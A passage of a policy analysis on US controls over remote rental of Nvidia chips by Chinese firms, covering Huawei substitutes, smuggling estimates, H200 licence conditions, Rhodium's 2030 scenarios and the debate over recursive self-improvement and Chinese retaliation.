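It is less certain whether Washington will keep up the pressure. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, relays reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November. At about the same time, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang after 11 days, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China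 syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should come back. These events may lead operators and their Chinese tenants to doubt that strict enforcement will last.

### Chinese chips and other substitutes

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, but not nearly enough of them. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Individual Chinese chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Siyuan 590, from its competitor Cambricon, are 55 to 75 per cent less powerful than Nvidia's H100, so a company needs two to four of them to replace an H100 and five to nine to replace Nvidia's B200.

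Chinese companies would need between 1.5 and 2.7 million Huawei chips to replace 670,000 rented H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk, China has acquired about 1.25 million of Huawei's two main earlier models since the start of 2024.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has been more optimistic about Chinese production. It forecast that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough to make tens of millions of Huawei AI processors a year if SMIC used all of it for them. But SMIC also has to make chips for phones and cars, and the processors must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024, to become finished AI chips.

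Smuggling is a bigger substitute for now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is almost the same as King's figure for rentals. Stricter rules on rentals will make smuggling more profitable, but smugglers do not seem able to meet the demand. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November, before BIS released its rule, that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

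A Chinese developer can also use other companies' chips to reach users by publishing a model's weights. A Malaysian or American cloud company can then run the model for its own customers, and section 744.24 does not apply as long as the cloud company is not doing this for a Chinese company. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread in this way. This arrangement does not help with training, and the developer earns little from it, but people outside China can use Chinese models even if China is short of chips.

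None of these substitutes could replace large rented clusters within a year or two. One other could, and it is up to Washington.

### Selling H200s to China while restricting rentals

The case-by-case review of H200 exports to China, which BIS began in January 2026, comes with strict conditions. The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States;
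- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples of the chips before they leave;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The last condition exists because a data centre in Shanghai can also rent out its chips. The applicant must list remote users and explain how the buyer will limit cloud services, including training. BIS was already checking remote users inside China ten months before it required licences for remote access elsewhere.

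The two policies are inconsistent. King cites reports that BIS caps H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer. A Chinese company could therefore get permission to own 75,000 H200s in Shanghai, about a hundred times as many as its supplier may put in a Johor data centre for it without a section 744.24 licence. Yet the United States could more easily take away the chips in Johor.

BIS could answer that the H200 is an older chip and that BIS limits how many can go to China, while Chinese companies were renting the newest Blackwells without limit. That is a reason to restrict Blackwell rentals, but it does not explain why BIS counts rented H200s towards the same threshold.

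The difference between H200 and Blackwell chips may also be small. IFP estimates that Blackwell clusters have only a 1.5-fold advantage in training, so a Chinese laboratory using H200s could match an American training cluster at about 50 per cent extra cost. For running finished models, IFP finds that the chips are nearly equal on many tasks, but that Blackwells are up to five times better on the tasks that suit them best.

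Large H200 sales would undo much of what the rental rule achieves, but they do not seem to have happened so far. Spheron, a cloud computing company, reports that sales have stayed far below the approved volume, partly because of Beijing. If so, the Chinese government is currently doing more than BIS to keep H200s out of China.

### Would rentals keep China dependent on American technology?

Opponents of tighter rules, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that China will build its own chip industry faster if it cannot use American chips. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them, and its money goes to American suppliers rather than Huawei. Washington can also cut off its access in a crisis, when the loss would do the most damage.

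Rented chips do give the United States more control than chips it has sold. But that control matters only if Washington is prepared to use it, and the threat of cutting off access weakens over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. By the end of such a contract, they would have trained several generations of models, and they would keep the weights after losing the chips.

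Rentals also probably don't slow China's chip industry much. Beijing is pushing for self-reliance whether or not companies can rent abroad, as its attitude to the H200 suggests. IFP expects even direct sales of American chips would do little to slow the effort. As long as factories and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, extra customers give it more money but not more chips straight away, though that money could matter over five or ten years.

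Rhodium compared two policies up to 2030. In one, Chinese companies freely rent computing power through American cloud companies. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200 chip sales to China. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, depending on how successful China's own chip production is.

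| Policy | Chinese chip production disappoints | Chinese chip production succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If opponents of the restrictions are entirely right, strict enforcement would cause Chinese chip production to succeed, while allowing rentals would cause it to disappoint. Even then, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and in 2027 it would be twelvefold under strict enforcement but only sevenfold if rentals were allowed. On these numbers, restriction does at least as well until 2030. The harm could come after that, when China would have a strong chip industry that it might otherwise have lacked.

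Rhodium thinks the most likely result is partial enforcement rather than either policy, with the US government holding back for fear of Chinese retaliation while China continues to build its own industry. That result would combine the drawbacks of both policies.

### Are the costs smaller than the gain?

American chipmakers' losses are limited because, while demand exceeds supply, chips that cannot go to Chinese tenants can usually go to other customers. The falling price of B300 rentals in Asia shows that this takes time. Losses are harder to make up for Southeast Asian data-centre operators and banks, and some of those losses fall on Americans. Garcia Herrero notes that US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre companies and are considering selling all four, though it is now a worse time to sell.

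The largest potential harm from the restrictions is Chinese retaliation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and its truce with the United States ends on 10 January 2027. A serious interruption to that supply could cost the American economy far more than Nvidia earns from chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

People disagree about how much a delay matters because they disagree about how AI will develop. Anthropic and others think that AI may soon do most of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whoever is ahead when that begins could pull away from everyone else, so a lead of a few months might be decisive. They also argue that American companies can slow down and make their models safer only if Chinese companies are slowed too. In a paper on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic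 warns against an authoritarian victory "on the back of American compute". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards self-improvement as another step in normal development, in which case a delay of a few months would achieve little and Nvidia would lose a market. Both companies' views match their commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells to them.

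*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, so they need to be combined with sustained investment at home. On that view, the restrictions are worthwhile only if the United States uses the time well, which BIS does not control.
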